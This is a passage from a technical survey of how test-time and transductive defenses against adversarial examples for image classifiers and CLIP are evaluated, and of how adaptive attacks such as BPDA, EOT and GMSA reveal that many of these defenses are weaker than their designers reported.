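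Liu and colleagues concluded that DiffPure mostly evades attacks through randomness and does little to remove perturbations. They therefore trained the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations reshaped to look more like Gaussian noise. This addresses the weakness more directly than adding randomness, but it means the defense can no longer use an off-the-shelf diffusion model.

Other defenses change the amount of noise. *NADD* (2026) amplifies it, and *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) sets it separately for each image, using the length of the network's output s. In the second design, an attacker can change the noise level by changing the image. An evaluation that treats the noise level as fixed would leave this dependence out of the gradient, much as earlier code left out the guidance.

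TARO, a defense from May 2026, has been tested against the smooth attack from *DiffBreak*. On CIFAR-10, *TARO* (2026) reports that the attack reduced accuracy to 0.0% for a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model and for a purifier that removes the noise in one step, while TARO remained substantially more robust. The attack averaged 20 draws per step, compared with 128 in Kassis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, so it may have been too weak for a new random defense. TARO also withstood a transfer attack, but those images were computed against DiffPure rather than TARO.

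## Testing defenses that optimize during inference

DiffPure follows a fixed denoising schedule. Other defenses solve a small optimization problem for each image before they classify it. They use an auxiliary loss A that needs no label, such as how much the network's output changes when the image is cropped or shifted, and take N steps that lower it:

x_{k+1} = x_k − η · ∇A(x_k).

The classifier then labels the final image, x_N. Some defenses adjust the values passed between the network's layers instead of the pixels. Both approaches are based on the idea that an attack disturbs some regularity of clean images and that restoring the regularity removes the attack.

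An attacker who computes the gradient through all N steps has to multiply N matrices:

∂x_N/∂x_0 = (I − ηH_{N−1}) ⋯ (I − ηH_0),

where H_k is the matrix of second derivatives of A at x_k. In a direction where ηH is 0.5 at every step, 40 steps shrink the gradient about a trillionfold. Where it is −0.5, they magnify it about 11 million times. Many defenses avoid this by stepping along the sign of ∇A, as PGD does. But the sign has zero derivative almost everywhere, so each matrix becomes the identity, and even the exact gradient carries no information about how the optimization will respond to a change in the image.

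### Nine defenses re-tested

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine of these defenses on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The table names each one after its lead designer and gives its running time as a multiple of the static model's:

| Defense | What it adjusts | Reported accuracy | Re-measured accuracy | Static model | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang | Features, by solving a differential equation | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
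| Wu | Image, to raise the loss for every class | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Hwang | Image, to look clean to a detector | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Mao | Image, to give altered copies similar features | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Alfarra | Image, to raise the network's confidence | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Qian | Image, to look clean to a detector (one step) | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
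| Chen | Activations, to fit patterns found in clean data | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Shi | Image, to make predictions for altered copies agree | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Yoon | Image, to remove noise | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Chen's defense is the only one tested with a different perturbation budget, 2/255. Its designers reported 50%, and Croce and colleagues got the 34.5% when they tried to reproduce that test.

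The first five defenses use static models that were already robust, and none of them improved on those models. Four made them less robust, three by one or two points and Hwang's by 5.5.

The other four defenses started from static models with little or no robustness. Yoon's defense gained the most, but its 33.7% is still below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The true figure may be lower because the attack took only ten steps, although it averaged 200 random draws at each step. Yoon's original evaluation used BPDA to treat the purifier as if it did nothing. This approximation was unnecessary because the purifier only runs a network forward several times, so ordinary backpropagation can compute its gradient.

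### A defense that cannot change an answer

Alfarra's defense, called the anti-adversary, starts from the network's own answer ŷ for an image x. It then takes two gradient steps that make the network more confident in that answer:

x′ = argmin_{x′} L(f(x′), ŷ).

Raising the network's confidence in ŷ doesn't change the predicted class. Apart from rare numerical errors, the defended and static models therefore give every image the same label, and any adversarial example for one also fools the other. Their true robust accuracies must be equal, so any measured improvement comes from a failure of the attack.

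The attack fails because the defense makes the network so confident that the gradient of cross-entropy nearly vanishes. If the correct class's probability rises from 0.7 to 0.99999, the gradient with respect to its raw score shrinks from 0.3 to 0.00001. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, but the losses it compares barely differ between candidate images.

Croce and colleagues switched to RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label. With 10,000 queries per image, it left both the defended and the static model at 66.6% accuracy. Transferring APGD's perturbations from the static model reduced both to 63.7%, which is the better estimate of their robustness. Alfarra and his co-authors had also tried a label-only attack, but it hardly worked, leaving both models at 86.0% compared with 88.0% on clean images.

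### Attacking every stage of a purifier

Shi's purifier relies on a classifier giving similar outputs for two altered versions, a₁(x) and a₂(x), of a clean image. It adjusts the image to reduce

‖f(a₁(x)) − f(a₂(x))‖₂.

It takes five steps under each of eleven limits on how much it may change the image, then keeps the version with the lowest loss. This adds 110 forward and backward passes per image.

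The reported 51.02% came from transferring a one-step attack on the static model to the full defense. In the original evaluation, this attack often did more damage than PGD, which is a sign of gradient masking.

The simplest BPDA attack would compute the gradient at the final purified image and apply it directly to the input. Croce and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at the images x_k that the purifier passes through on the way:

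g = average over k of ∇L(f(x_k), y).

The attack is meant to push every intermediate image toward a wrong class. This probably helps because a small change to the input can make the purifier choose a different final image. If all the candidates fool the classifier, the attack works whichever one the purifier chooses.

After 1,000 steps of APGD with this gradient, accuracy was 3.7%. The paper gives no result for the same attack without the averaging, so the large number of steps may explain part of the attack's success.

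A similar approximation broke Chen's defense, which adds offsets to the network's activations. Its designers had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because it would have to drive the offsets to zero and differentiate through their optimization. But an attacker only needs a wrong answer, whatever the offsets are. Croce and colleagues ran the defense to get its offsets, held them fixed, and computed the gradient of the final forward pass. With this gradient, the same 20-step PGD attack reduced accuracy to 9.5% instead of 34.5%, and APGD reduced it to 5.6%.

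### Transfer tests that submitted clean images

AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, which inflated the transfer results for both Mao's defense and Kang's defense, SODEF. SODEF's static model withstands AutoAttack on 53.9% of images, so at least that share of the "adversarial" images passed to SODEF were clean. The images on which AutoAttack succeeded are also weak. It stops soon after crossing the decision boundary, so a slight change in the classifier can undo the error.

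Croce and colleagues repeated the transfer with APGD, keeping the perturbations with the highest loss whether or not they had fooled the static model:

| Defense | Static model | Transfer from AutoAttack | Transfer of high-loss images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| SODEF, ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |
| Wu's defense, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 63.0% | 69.2% | 65.9% |

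This correction alone turned SODEF's apparent gain of about seven points into a small loss. With a larger static model, which had 66.56% robust accuracy on its own, SODEF's robust accuracy fell from the reported 71.28% to 64.20%.

The better transfer attack wasn't strong enough against Wu's hedge defense. This defense takes 20 steps from a random start to raise the sum of the losses for all classes, on the theory that wrong predictions are easier to change than right ones. Croce and colleagues attacked a version with only five defense steps, using BPDA and averaging over four random starts, then tested the resulting images on the full defense. Accuracy fell to 61.1%, or 61.0% when they counted the worse result from this attack and the transfer attack for each image. With two other static models, accuracy was 59.2% and 45.2% with the defense, compared with 59.2% and 45.0% without it.

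Mao's defense also used the other images in its batch, which were under attack too. When Croce and colleagues gave it separate comparison images that the attacker could not see, the defense was no more robust than the static model, even against the transfer attack.

### Checking the static model first

A comparison with the static model is reliable only if the attack on that model is strong. Qian's static model appeared to have 65.40% robust accuracy under a 100-step attack, but APGD reduced it to 7.7%. Perturbations made on this model transferred less well to the full defense than perturbations made on an unrelated, adversarially trained network, which was a warning sign that the first figure was too high. The full defense adds only one differentiable step, so the evaluators could run APGD directly through it. With 100 restarts, they measured 12.6% robust accuracy.

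A poorly trained static model can also make a defense look useful. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, Hwang's defense appeared to raise accuracy from 10.5% to 62.0% at a budget of 12/255. A direct attack reduced accuracy to 29.1%, and a longer one reduced it to 25.0%. That is still above the static model's 10.5%, but Croce and colleagues could get more than 40% from standard adversarial training alone.

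### The recommended steps

The most effective attack differed from one defense to the next, so Croce and colleagues did not propose a standard test. They recommended these steps:

1. **Transfer attacks from the static model,** and from other public models, using high-loss perturbations. This was enough to remove SODEF's gain.
2. **Run attacks that need no gradients.** Use Square Attack, which looks at scores, and RayS, which looks only at labels. A large gap between the two suggests that the scores are misleading, as they were for the anti-adversary.
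3. **Attack the full defense with its real gradient** wherever possible, using APGD with several losses and restarts. Yoon's and Qian's defenses both allowed this.
4. **Use BPDA if the gradient fails,** and try more than one stand-in. Besides treating the optimization as if it did nothing, try gradients from its intermediate results.
5. **Deal with randomness** by averaging over draws or fixing the seed at each attack step.
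6. **Design an attack for the particular defense.** It should do more damage than the attacks that ignore the defense. If it does less, as in the original evaluations of Mao's and Hwang's defenses, the attack needs more work.

They also asked evaluators to weigh any gain against the added computation. They still considered the approach promising, and suggested that slow inference could become a strength if it increased the attacker's computation even more than the defender's.

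### CLIP and the test-time counterattack

Several years later, similar defenses appeared for CLIP, a model that matches images to text. CLIP has an image encoder f and a text encoder g, trained together on 400 million captioned images. To classify a photograph x, it compares f(x) with g's encodings of "a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog" and so on, and picks the closest match. It can therefore sort images into classes it wasn't specifically trained to recognize.

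In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) found that CLIP's accuracy across 12 datasets fell from 66.5% on clean images to 3.4% under ten-step PGD with a budget of only 1/255. Adversarial training of the image encoder raised accuracy under attack to between 23% and 31%, but lowered clean accuracy to between 43% and 54%. A test-time defense that leaves the weights unchanged might avoid that loss.

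Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, proposed such a defense, called test-time counterattack (TTC). They added small random noise n to an image and measured how far its features moved:

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.

Features of adversarial images moved less than those of clean images, a pattern they called "false stability". TTC uses it as follows:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to the image and compute τ.
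2. If τ is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and classify the noisy version.
3. Otherwise, take two PGD steps that move the features as far as possible from where they started, keeping the change within 4/255.
4. Average the starting noise and the perturbations after each step, with weights of about 2%, 12% and 87%, add the result to the image, and classify it.

The second step protects clean images, which the counterattack could otherwise damage. The third step needs no label. It assumes that the attack has trapped the image in a bad region of feature space and that moving it out in almost any direction is an improvement.

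False stability, in which small noise disturbs adversarial images less than clean ones, was measured on images that PGD had optimized only to raise CLIP's classification loss. Wu et al. had based the hedge defense on the opposite finding, that small noise disturbs adversarial images more. The difference evidently depends on the model and the attack, so an attacker may be able to change it. Xing et al. themselves noted that adaptive attacks had defeated earlier test-time defenses.

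### CLIP-MAD and the shared assumption

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (ICML 2026) re-examined six CLIP defenses and found that all six failed under basic adaptive attacks. It concluded that the designers had substantially overestimated the defenses' robustness. Each defense measures a property of the image that its designers assumed would differ between clean and adversarial inputs, then uses that measurement to decide whether to keep or change the static model's answer.

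That decision gives the attacker a way through. The attacker needs an image that CLIP misclassifies and that the measurement places among the clean ones, because the defense will then keep CLIP's wrong answer. Against TTC, for example, one could look for

max_δ L(x + δ, y) subject to E_n[τ(x + δ)] ≥ 0.2,

averaging over the noise n as in EOT. If the search succeeds, TTC skips its counterattack and adds only random noise, which gives CLIP no robustness by itself. This is the same problem as fooling a classifier and its detector together, so the orthogonal and selective attacks that Bryniarski and colleagues used on detectors should apply here too.

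The study's own attack, CLIP-MAD ("manipulating assumed difference"), widens the range of adversarial images so that the assumed difference no longer holds. It avoids computing the gradient through the whole defense, which takes a lot of compute. Evaluators can also add it to existing attacks to strengthen them. Across 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the robustness of several kinds of test-time defense.

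TTC's measurement may be unreliable even without an adaptive attacker. *TTP* (2025) reports that the measurement detects adversarial images poorly and generalizes badly across datasets and network designs.

### Images that the model already got wrong

Malik and colleagues found a separate problem in how some of these defenses count successes. It affects two that correct CLIP's features directly, AOM (2025) and Defend-CLIP (2026). Both add noise to several copies of the image and average the resulting features to get an anchor. They then move the original features toward the anchor and beyond it:

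f_new = f(x) + α · (anchor − f(x)), with α = 1.2.

AOM does this to every image, and Defend-CLIP only to those that its own noise measurement flags.

The flaw arises when an evaluator attacks images that CLIP already misclassifies. PGD raises the loss for the true label, so it pushes the features away from the true class even when they are already outside it. The correction then reverses the push and can overshoot into the true class. If it does, the evaluator counts the image as robust, although undefended CLIP misclassified it before the attack.

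Suppose the true class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class is −1 in an unattacked image. The attack lowers the lead to −6, and the noisy copies average −1.5. With α = 2, the corrected lead is −6 + 2 × 4.5 = +3, so the image counts as correctly classified. With α = 1.2, the corrected lead is −0.6, and the image stays misclassified. Without an attack, the noise would barely move the lead from −1, so the correction would have almost nothing to reverse.

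Malik and colleagues tested this explanation on more than 140,000 images, about a third of which CLIP misclassifies. The correction fixed almost none of those misclassified images when they had not been attacked, but up to two thirds when they had. At the most favorable settings, measured accuracy reached 73.5% at a budget of 1/255 and 85.3% at 16/255, well above CLIP's 66.5% on clean images. At Defend-CLIP's published settings, accuracy was inflated less, by 3.7 points at a budget of 1/255, 4.5 at 4/255 and 0.5 at 16/255.

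Another defense is based on a related observation. In *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, Liu, Chen and colleagues found that under varied image transformations, the features of adversarial images shift consistently in one dominant direction, while those of clean images scatter. If that direction leads back toward the true class, an evaluator has to make sure that the defense isn't inferring the label from the attack.

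To avoid the flaw, Malik and colleagues attack only the images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly and pass the rest through the defense unperturbed. Zhang and colleagues had instead attacked every image when evaluating "Ensemble everything everywhere", because that defense is random. An evaluator can reconcile the two practices by scoring both the original and the perturbed version of each image and keeping the lower result, since the unaltered image is always within the attacker's budget. A defended model then can't score higher under attack than it does on clean images.

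Some of Malik and colleagues' corrected results still break that rule:

| Defense | No attack | Budget 1/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 62.57% | 32.35% | 23.31% | 9.74% | 5.52% |
| AOM | 50.60% | 55.86% | 49.62% | 30.83% | 13.33% |
| MAC | 66.14% | 23.72% | 33.29% | 18.98% | 8.75% |
| Defend-CLIP | 62.70% | 47.42% | 46.85% | 28.14% | 10.64% |
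| ReACT-CLIP | 65.38% | 58.47% | 61.04% | 59.92% | 59.83% |

AOM's robust accuracy at 1/255 can't be 55.86%, because its accuracy on the original images is 50.60% and an attacker can submit those unchanged. Robust accuracy also can't rise with the perturbation budget, because every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 4/255. So MAC's robust accuracy at 4/255 is at most 23.72%, and ReACT-CLIP's is at most 58.47% at every larger budget.

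### How the newest defenses test themselves

These contradictions arise because the attacks are computed without the defense. For ReACT-CLIP, Malik and colleagues computed every perturbation on undefended CLIP, assuming an attacker who has the public model but doesn't know that a defense is in place. They state this assumption and list TTC, AOM, Defend-CLIP, MAC and R-TPT among the methods evaluated in the same way. MAC, from *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026), uses several views of the image to guide its counterattack. R-TPT, by Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), adjusts the text prompt for each image. Such attackers may well exist, but the results correspond only to the first of Croce and colleagues' six steps.

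ReACT-CLIP uses the same kind of correction as AOM but adjusts its strength to the image. It compares how far the features move under weak and stronger noise:

r = (d_high − d_low) / d_low.

The defense uses more noise to build the anchor when r is larger. It also adds r to a measure of how much CLIP's prediction changes when the image is slightly altered, and corrects the image only if the sum is at least 0.7. This test left 95.4% of the clean images uncorrected and flagged 93.2% of the images attacked at 1/255 and 99.98% of those attacked at 8/255.

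Accuracy of about 60% even at 16/255 is a reason to doubt the attack, not evidence that the defense is strong. A stronger attack on undefended CLIP moves the features further, which makes the image easier to detect and correct. On nine of the datasets, 100-step PGD at 16/255 left ReACT-CLIP with 64.25% accuracy, almost the same as its 64.59% on clean images. An attacker who knew about the defense could move the features less and try to stay below the detection threshold.

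Another defense, from *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), edits one layer of CLIP so that the typical effect of an attack produces a strong signal in a chosen direction. If the signal exceeds a threshold, the defense moves the image's features two steps away from their current position and one step toward those of clean images. It raised average accuracy over 16 datasets from 1.0% to 52.3% under ten-step PGD at 1/255.

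That PGD attack targets CLIP's classification loss, and an attacker who knows about the signal would also try to suppress it. The paper names the Honeypot defense (also called Trapdoor), which Bryniarski and colleagues defeated, as a forerunner. The new signal doesn't depend on particular classes, which may change how hard it is to avoid, but the 52.3% is weak evidence of how the defense would perform against an attacker who tries to avoid the signal.

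Other new defenses also keep much of the same design but change the measurement. *TTP* adds padding around the image and checks how far CLIP's similarity scores shift. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gradually removes fine detail and finds that the features of adversarial images become highly inconsistent. Both patterns may hold for existing attacks, but a designer also has to show that they survive an attack designed to erase them.

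*ATAC* (2025) corrects CLIP's features based on how they shift when the image is flipped, rotated or otherwise altered, and it reports some robustness against adaptive attacks. An independent evaluator could start by treating those alterations as random draws and attacking the corrected features with EOT.

ReACT-CLIP should be easier to test than most of the nine earlier defenses because it has no optimization loop. It needs 14 forward passes through the image encoder per image, and an attacker can backpropagate through all of them. Only the yes-or-no decision to correct has no useful gradient. An evaluator can handle that decision with two attacks, one that assumes the correction always happens and one that tries to fool CLIP while keeping the total below 0.7. Both attacks would average over the noise. Testing each result on the complete defense and keeping the more damaging one would give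 a much more informative figure than the current 58.47%.

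## Testing defenses that learn from the test inputs

Most defenses that optimize during inference process each image separately. A transductive defense instead learns a new model from the unlabeled test inputs it has received, usually a whole batch, and then uses that model to label them. This approach is closer to the constantly changing models that Goodfellow called for.

### The transductive game

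*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the evaluation as a game. Let D be the labeled training data and U a batch of clean test images.

1. The defender trains a starting model F on D. The attacker knows this model.
2. The attacker changes each image in U within the perturbation budget and submits the result, U′.
3. The defender runs a learning procedure Γ and gets a new model, F* = Γ(F, D, U′).
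4. The evaluator measures the accuracy of F* on U′.

An ordinary fixed classifier is the special case in which Γ ignores U′.

As with dent, the defender adapts the model after the attacker submits the inputs, so the attacker doesn't have access to the final model's gradients. However, an attacker who knows Γ can still simulate the adaptation. Seeing a whole batch may also help the defender, because many copies of the same mistake form a suspicious cluster.

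### A guarantee with rejection

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved that a learner can cope with arbitrary changes to the test inputs, with no perturbation budget at all, if it may decline to classify some of them. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works with a fixed class C of candidate classifiers:

1. Choose a classifier h from C that fits the labeled training data.
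2. Look for another classifier c in C that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. Reject every input on which h and c disagree, and go back to step 2. Stop when no such c exists.

If the true labeling rule f belongs to C, Rejectron mislabels at most a share ε of the test inputs it accepts. The rule f agrees with h on the training data, because h fits that data perfectly. If h mislabeled more than a share ε of the accepted test inputs, f would qualify as c, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron also rejects few ordinary inputs, because it never rejects a training example and ordinary test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples.

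The bound depends on the VC dimension d of the class C, which is the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. With n training and n test examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The share of submitted inputs that the system accepts and mislabels, and the share of the original clean inputs that it would reject, are each at most

√((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

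Rejectron is deterministic, so its guarantee doesn't rely on private randomness. It holds even if the attacker can predict exactly which inputs the system will reject.

The assumptions rule out most practical uses with neural networks. The true rule has to belong to C and stay the same between training and testing. With 50,000 training examples and as many test inputs, the bound falls below 10% only if d is 15 or less, but the VC dimension of a modern network is far larger. The theorem also allows the system to reject every image that the attacker has changed, even harmlessly.

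Chen and colleagues observed both problems when they tested a one-round neural version, URejectron, on traffic signs. URejectron trains a second network to tell training images from test images, then rejects images that look too much like test images to that network. It rejected adversarial examples made with PGD but accepted those from another standard attack, which caused many errors. It also rejected every image in a set of slightly brightened photographs, although the classifier labeled 98.9% of them correctly.

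### A guarantee without rejection

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, considered perturbations of limited size and a learner that must label everything. Let γ be the attacker's budget. Their learner picks a classifier that meets two conditions:

- It labels every training input correctly, along with everything within γ of it.
- It gives each received test input z the same label as everything within γ of z. The learner doesn't know whether that label is correct.

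The original image x lies within γ of z, so the classifier must give both the same label. Every error on an attacked image is therefore also an error on the clean image behind it, and standard learning theory limits those. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is at most

(d · log₂ 2n + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

For d = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, this is 14%. Goldwasser and colleagues' formula gives 53%, but it covers a much stronger attacker.

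The theorem assumes that some classifier in the class makes no errors at a budget of 2γ, because a point within γ of z can be as far as 2γ from x. If no classifier is that good, the bound becomes twice the best achievable error at 2γ, plus a term that shrinks as n grows. On CIFAR-10, a guarantee at 8/255 would therefore depend on robustness at 16/255. The best model in RobustBench's documentation errs on 26% of images at 8/255. If the best achievable error at 16/255 were no lower than 26%, the guarantee would allow errors on at least 52% of images.

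Montasser and colleagues presented their result as an exponential improvement. The best bounds then known for fixed robust classifiers allowed the number of training examples to grow exponentially with d, while theirs grew only linearly. Hanneke and Shaeiri later proved, in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026), that a fixed classifier also needs only linearly many examples, and without the doubled budget. Their method trains many robust classifiers, each on a random subset of about half the data, and takes a majority vote. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026), a concurrent paper by Montasser, reached the same result for the case where some classifier in the class makes no robust errors on the data.

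Learning from the test inputs may still save computation. According to Hanneke and Shaeiri, Montasser also proved that for some classes, a learner that can only call a robust training routine can need exponentially many calls in d. But the theory no longer gives a reason to expect transduction to need less training data.

### What the evaluator has to decide

The rules of the game can change the result as much as the attack does. Chen and colleagues identified three choices.

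Retraining starts from secret random weights and uses random starts for PGD, so an attacker can simulate the defense but can't reproduce the exact model.

**Leaked states.** Some defenses carry information from one batch to the next. For each test image, runtime masking and cleansing (RMC), published in 2020, finds the 1,024 most similar examples in a store of clean and adversarial training images and fine-tunes the network on them. It then starts from the fine-tuned network when the next image arrives. An attacker who obtains the current network has a large advantage over one who has to guess it. Dent resets after every batch, so it has no such state to leak.

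An attacker who controls many inputs can choose which ones arrive in the same batch. Earlier evaluations kept the inputs in their natural order, which favors the defender.

Chen and colleagues mostly chose the rules that favor the defense: secret randomness, no leaks and natural order. A real attacker might therefore do better than the attacks in their tests.

### An attack with a second problem inside it

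Let θ* be the weights of the defender's final model. The attacker wants the batch that does the most damage to the model trained on that same batch:

max over U′ of L(θ*, U′), where θ* minimizes L_d(θ, D, U′).

L is the attacker's loss and L_d is the defender's training loss. The problem has two levels because evaluating each candidate batch requires first solving the defender's training problem.

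Changing the batch affects the attacker's loss directly and also through the weights:

dL/dU′ = ∂L/∂U′ + (∂θ*/∂U′)ᵀ · ∂L/∂θ.

PGD on a fixed model uses only the first term. If training reached an exact minimum, the derivative in the second term would be

∂θ*/∂U′ = −H⁻¹ · ∂²L_d/∂θ∂U′,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_d with respect to the weights. A network with a million weights has an H with a trillion entries. Real training also stops before an exact minimum and ends somewhere different on every run, so the formula wouldn't hold exactly anyway. Chen and colleagues considered BPDA unsuitable too, since a whole training run is much harder to imitate than a step that cleans up an image.

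### Simulating the defender

Their first attempt, the fixed-point attack, alternates between the two sides:

1. Attack the current model to get a perturbed batch.
2. Run the defender's procedure on that batch, with the attacker's own random draws, to get a new model.
3. Measure how much damage the batch does to the new model.
4. Repeat from step 1 with the new model, and finally submit the batch that did the most damage in step 3.

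Alternating between updating the attack and adapting the model can cycle without making progress. Training on a batch that fools one model may make the next model resistant to it, and the batch optimized against that next model may then lose the changes that worked before.

The Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA) keeps every model it has produced. In step 1, it looks for perturbations that work against all of them at once, in the hope that they will also work against the one the defender eventually trains. If F_0, …, F_i are the models so far, one version maximizes the average loss over them and the other maximizes the smallest:

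- GMSA-AVG: (1/(i + 1)) · Σ_j L(F_j, U′)
- GMSA-MIN: min_j L(F_j, U′)

With ten rounds and 100 PGD steps in each, GMSA-AVG needs 5,500 gradient computations per image, because later rounds attack more models. It also runs the defender's procedure ten times, which usually takes most of the computation.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The fourth defense in Chen and colleagues' tests, DANN, was an existing method for adapting a network to a new kind of data. They trained it from scratch on each attacked batch, using labeled clean images and unlabeled attacked ones. It learns features that help with classification but don't reveal which of the two groups an image came from. The last row of the table is their own defense, which retrains the network adversarially for each batch. The budget is 8/255, and the GMSA column gives the lower result of the two versions:

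| Defense | Static model | Transfer from AutoAttack | Fixed-point attack | GMSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary network | 0.0% | 94.2% | 8.5% | 8.0% |
| RMC, adversarially trained network | 44.3% | 77.9% | 40.8% | 39.6% |
| Dent, most robust of seven networks | 58.0% | 64.4% | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| DANN | 0.0% | 66.6% | 54.0% | 5.5% |
| Adversarial retraining | 45.3% | 72.1% | 58.6% | 54.1% |

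RMC's high scores should have raised suspicion even without a new attack, because with an ordinary network its accuracy was higher under transferred PGD (97.6%) than on clean images (93.1%). RMC stores correctly labeled adversarial examples made on the same kind of network. A transferred attack probably makes a test image resemble stored attacks on images of the same class, which helps RMC find the right label. Simulating RMC in the attack was enough to remove this advantage, even with the simpler fixed-point attack. RMC also made an adversarially trained network less robust, by about five points on average over five repeats.

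Dent appeared to add 21 to 27 points to seven adversarially trained networks when AutoAttack ran directly on the adapting model. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the largest gain was 2.4 points, and one network lost 0.6. Simulating the adaptation made almost no difference against Dent. Plain PGD on the static model was enough to remove most of the gain, provided that it was set to find confident errors instead of stopping just past the decision boundary.

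The order of batches mattered more for dent. Its training loss rewards varied predictions across a batch, which suits batches that contain a mixture of classes. Chen and colleagues pooled up to 256 attacked images and sorted them by label before submitting them, so each batch contained only some of the classes. All seven networks then did worse with dent than without it, by 2.5 to 7.7 points.

DANN provides the clearest evidence for attacking several simulated models together, since the fixed-point attack left it with 54.0% accuracy and GMSA-AVG left it with 5.5%. An evaluator should run both versions of GMSA, because on MNIST GMSA-AVG left DANN with 79.4% accuracy while GMSA-MIN reduced it to 6.2%.

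### The exception: retraining with fresh randomness

Adversarial retraining was much more robust. After receiving a batch, the defender adversarially trains a new network from scratch, with new random draws. Under the strongest attack, this raised accuracy from 45.3% to 54.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.6% to 94.3% on MNIST. Chen and colleagues called the result somewhat surprising.

The procedure does not seem to learn from the test inputs. If it doesn't, it is a randomized ensemble with unlimited members, and the defender draws one after the attacker has committed to an input. The benefit then comes from hiding the network's weights and can be real, as it can with a secret seed.

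The 54.1% is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack could probably lower it. The attacker can't predict the new network but knows the training procedure and can sample as many networks from it as their compute allows. Attacks on one network left about 59% accuracy, and attacking ten together lowered this to 54.1%. Chen and colleagues did not report results for 20 or 50. They also used PGD on the average or smallest loss, and attacks on the average loss had badly overestimated the robustness of other randomized ensembles. Dbouk and Shanbhag's ARC would be a natural next test, as would the momentum and skip gradients that helped perturbations transfer between random image transformations.

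Chen and colleagues measured a gain of 8.8 points with ResNet-20. As a rough comparison, drawing at random from a few known ResNet-20 networks raised accuracy by 3.8 points over a single network in Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests with ARC. The difference may come partly from the unlimited supply of secret networks and partly from the weaker attack.

The defense requires a very large amount of computation. Training took 110 passes through 50,000 images with ten-step PGD, which is about 33 million gradient computations if PGD runs on half of the images. That is 3,300 per test image if one network serves a test set of 10,000, and more than 250,000 per test image if it serves only a batch of 128. If training doesn't depend on the test inputs, the attacker can prepare ten or more networks once and reuse them against every batch, while the defender has to train a new one each time. The defender could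 answer faster by training a secret stock of networks in advance, but those weights could leak.

### Adding the option to reject

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, combined retraining with rejection. Their defense, TLDR, has two steps:

1. Retrain the network adversarially on the labeled training data and, at the same time, train it to give each test input the same label as its surroundings.
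2. Run PGD around each test input within a small radius, a quarter of the attacker's budget. If the label changes, reject the input.

The second step needs a different attack, because an adversarial image now has to be wrong and also far from any decision boundary. Let p(z) be the point within the rejection radius of z that comes closest to a boundary. Palumbo and colleagues maximized

L(h(z), y) + λ · ‖z − p(z)‖,

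which rewards images whose nearest boundary lies at the edge of the radius or beyond. They used this loss inside GMSA. If the simulated models often rejected or misclassified the clean image, the attack submitted that image unchanged, since rejecting a clean image counts as an error.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, TLDR's accuracy was 73.9% under this attack. It was 85.3% under GMSA with the ordinary loss, a weaker attack than simply transferring AutoAttack's images, which reduced accuracy to 75.6%.

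The 73.9% is not comparable with ordinary robust accuracy, because rejecting an attacked image counts as a success. TLDR rejected 20.8% of inputs, so it may have labeled as few as 53.1% correctly. That is close to what retraining achieves without rejection. Palumbo and colleagues also switched off each part of the defense in turn:

| | Learns from test inputs | Ignores test inputs |
|---|---|---|
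| May reject | 73.9% | 72.5% |
| Must answer | 51.6% | 51.6% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from rejection. Learning from the test inputs added 1.4 points when the defense could reject inputs, but nothing when it couldn't. It slightly reduced accuracy on MNIST. These results also support the view that the earlier gain from retraining came from secrecy.

TLDR's advantage over a fixed network that can reject inputs is less clear. Palumbo and colleagues report 63.4% for an adversarially trained network with rejection in their main results but 45.8% in a separate comparison of attack losses, apparently for the same kind of model and attack. Both figures are below TLDR's, but the size of its advantage depends greatly on which one is used.

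Their theory is more favorable to the combination. It requires a classifier with no errors at only two thirds of the attacker's budget, compared with twice the budget for transduction alone. But the learner has to work from the attacked images without the originals, and if it finds no classifier that meets its conditions, the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Attacks that spread through a batch

In the game so far, the attacker perturbs each image to fool the model on that image. If the model learns from test inputs, one person's images can also change the answers that other people get, which can't happen with a fixed model.

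The risk is greatest in ordinary test-time adaptation, which updates a model to cope with blur, noise or other changes in the data and usually isn't meant as a defense. Many of these methods rely on batch normalization, which rescales each internal value a using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that value across the batch:

a′ = (a − μ) / σ.

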